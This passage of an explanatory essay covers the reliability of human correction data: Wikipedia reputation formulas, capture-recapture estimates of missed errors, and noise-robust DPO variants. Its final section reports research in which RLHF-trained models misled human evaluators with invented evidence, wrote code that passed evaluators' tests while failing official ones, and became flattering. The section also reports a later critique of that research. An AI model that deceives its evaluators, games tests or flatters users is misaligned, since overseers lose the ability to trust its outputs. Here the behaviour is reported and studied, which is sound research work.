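> 7.85 × (share of the words kept) × (words added)^0.6 × log(1 + R)

The later editor's reputation, R, runs from 0.1 for newcomers to about 22,000. If an author adds 100 words and the next editor keeps 80, the author gains about 690 points when that editor has a reputation of 1,000, but only 9 when the editor is new.

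A second rule covers deletions, moves and reverts, which may add no new text. It uses the edit distance d between the version before the edit, the version after it and a later version:

> [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

The result is +1 if later editors kept the change and −1 if they undid it. The distance counts a replaced word as half a change, so an author whose 100-word paragraph is completely rewritten at the same length gets (100 − 50)/100 = +0.5, while one whose paragraph is removed gets −1. The final rule adds a tolerance for slight setbacks and a penalty for negative scores. Under this rule, a fully undone edit subtracts about nine times as much as a fully kept edit adds.

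Adler and de Alfaro tested whether an author's reputation predicted whether others would undo their next edits. On French Wikipedia, 5.7% of editing by registered users was short-lived, meaning that others almost completely undid it within a few revisions. For authors with low reputations, the figure was 23.9%, but these authors accounted for only 32% of all short-lived editing.

Volunteers also rated 680 revisions on Italian Wikipedia. They judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with 16% of the short-lived edits by other authors. A revert is therefore much better evidence of a bad edit when the author has a low reputation. A count of an author's past edits predicted short-lived work almost as well as the reputation score, though users could easily inflate their count if they knew it mattered.

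The method is weakest on text that nobody reads. Writers gain no reputation from a page that no one revises, so a careful writer on an obscure subject can keep the same reputation as a vandal. If ten people in turn fix a link or a category without reading the second paragraph, whoever wrote a false claim there gets credit ten times. A busy maintenance bot could have the same effect unless the system excludes bots.

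The published tests don't show how serious this is. They include no separate results for little-read pages, and the reported volunteer ratings cover only short-lived contributions, so they don't show how often bad text survives.

### Counting the errors nobody found

Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching and marking some fish, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the calculation to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. The same calculation also works for two people looking for errors in the same text.

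If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the errors that the first had found. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there must be 30:

> total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so both missed about 5.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction by Chapman, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through for two text classifiers, gives 29.5 errors, with a 95% interval from about 23 to 36. The reviewers have already found 25, so they may have missed none or as many as 11.

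The larger problem is that some errors are harder to see than others. If two reviewers check a text with 20 easy errors, which each has a 90% chance of spotting, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of spotting, each will find 20 errors on average, and about 16.4 will be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 24.4 errors, which implies that the reviewers together missed less than one, when they actually missed about 16. This happens even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because they find the same errors difficult.

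Software engineers ran into this problem after they adopted the method for code inspections. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates that adoption to 1992. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) observed that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

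Preferential edits, by contrast, make the estimate too high, because two people seldom make the same unnecessary change. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 "errors" were matters of taste and the second reviewer marked none of them, the correct estimate of the total is 15 × 15 / 10 = 22.5, and the estimated number missed falls from 5 to 2.5. Someone therefore has to remove such edits before counting. The estimate will also be too high if the reviewers divide the work, with one checking numbers and the other terminology.

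An ordinary revision history can't provide the two lists, because the second editor sees the text after the first has already removed errors. Both editors need to start from the same raw machine output. The 24 French abstracts that two groups edited separately would be a good test, because the research team also marked the errors itself and could compare the estimate with its own count.

### Wrong labels in preference training

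Even after such checks, some corrections in a dataset will be wrong. In preference training, a correction that made the text worse is a flipped label, because it tells the model to prefer the worse version. If ε is the share of flipped labels and p is the true preference for one of two texts, the preference in the data is

> (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true preference of 90% appears as 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Such flips leave the better text ahead but make its lead look smaller.

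Two corrected versions of DPO take the flip rate into account. Let m stand for the whole expression inside σ in the DPO formula, so that ordinary DPO maximizes the average of log σ(m). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, maximizes

> (1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)

This keeps the model from becoming extremely sure about any single pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that it doesn't recover the original preference. In the example it makes matters worse, because it mixes 20% of the reverse label into data that already contain 20% flips, and the model would learn a preference of about 64%. Their own method, rDPO, subtracts the reverse label instead:

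> [(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average this restores the true figure, since (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6 = 0.90, but it increases random error. The error limit in their theorem grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so with 40% flips a developer would need about 25 times as much data to get the same guarantee as with clean labels. This kind of correction is unworkable when the error rate is near 50%, which is roughly the rate when rejected pull requests serve as examples of bad code.

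Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. With these labels, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current preferences to estimate whether each pair is correct, flipped or a tie. The tie option is promising for preferential edits, where neither version is better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight and lowers it only if the model strongly disagrees with the label.

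Luo and colleagues compared the methods in October 2026, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often a separate scoring model preferred each method's output to that of DPO with no added flips, so 50% means the two were equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
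| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, perform well despite flipped labels, and unlike cDPO and rDPO they do so without being given the true flip rate. But they aren't good at finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at a flip rate of 20% most of its flags were wrong. Both also beat DPO without added flips, so part of their advantage may come from gentler training in general, or from handling errors already in the original data.

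A developer can't learn much more from one label per pair. Even if the developer knew that people prefer one text 90% of the time, a single vote for the other text could be a flipped label or an honest minority opinion. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell the two apart unless the true preference is very strong.

Editors' mistakes are also less random than the flips in these tests. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the chance of a flip depended on text length. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) got better results by training a model to predict flips from features such as length, but this works only if the developer chooses features that explain the mistakes.

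Luo and colleagues show in simulations that such patterns are hard to undo. They flipped labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between each method's learned preference and the true one. The angle was 0.59 for DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.15 for training on correct labels. Blind spots that editors share cause this kind of error. If all editors replace an unfamiliar but correct term, the data will consistently favor the wrong word.

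### Training away only the visible errors

A model that learns from human corrections may stop making the errors people notice and keep making the ones they miss. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used judgments of whole answers rather than edits. It tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a scoring model on human judgments and then trains the language model to score well.

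One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong but accepted, before | Wrong but accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
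| Questions, general scoring model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific scoring model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of its programs passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program was more readable and passed 58% of the official tests, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

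Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest official tests, rather than for human approval. They chose this reward because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests the weak training signal caused the problem.

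Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the original paper's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

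One corrected experiment doesn't show what happened in the others, but until someone repeats those too, the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The same caution applies to work that builds on them, such as *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as support for its theory of sudden changes in model behavior.

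Other evidence doesn't depend on this code. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. That case shows that training can reward a fault, but it is weaker evidence about errors that nobody notices, because users could see the flattery.

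Editors can also come to catch a smaller share of a model's errors without the model learning any new way to mislead them. If a model makes 10 visible and 10 hidden errors per document, editors who catch only the visible ones catch half. If training on their corrections then halves the visible errors and leaves the hidden ones unchanged, the total falls from 20 to 15, but editors catch only a third. They may also start to trust the model more because they see fewer mistakes.

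To tell this apart from a real increase in hidden errors, a developer has to count both kinds of error before and after training. Experts have to check a random sample, including outputs no editor changed, which is slow. None of these experiments trained on edits, so the number of hidden errors that correction data adds is still unknown.
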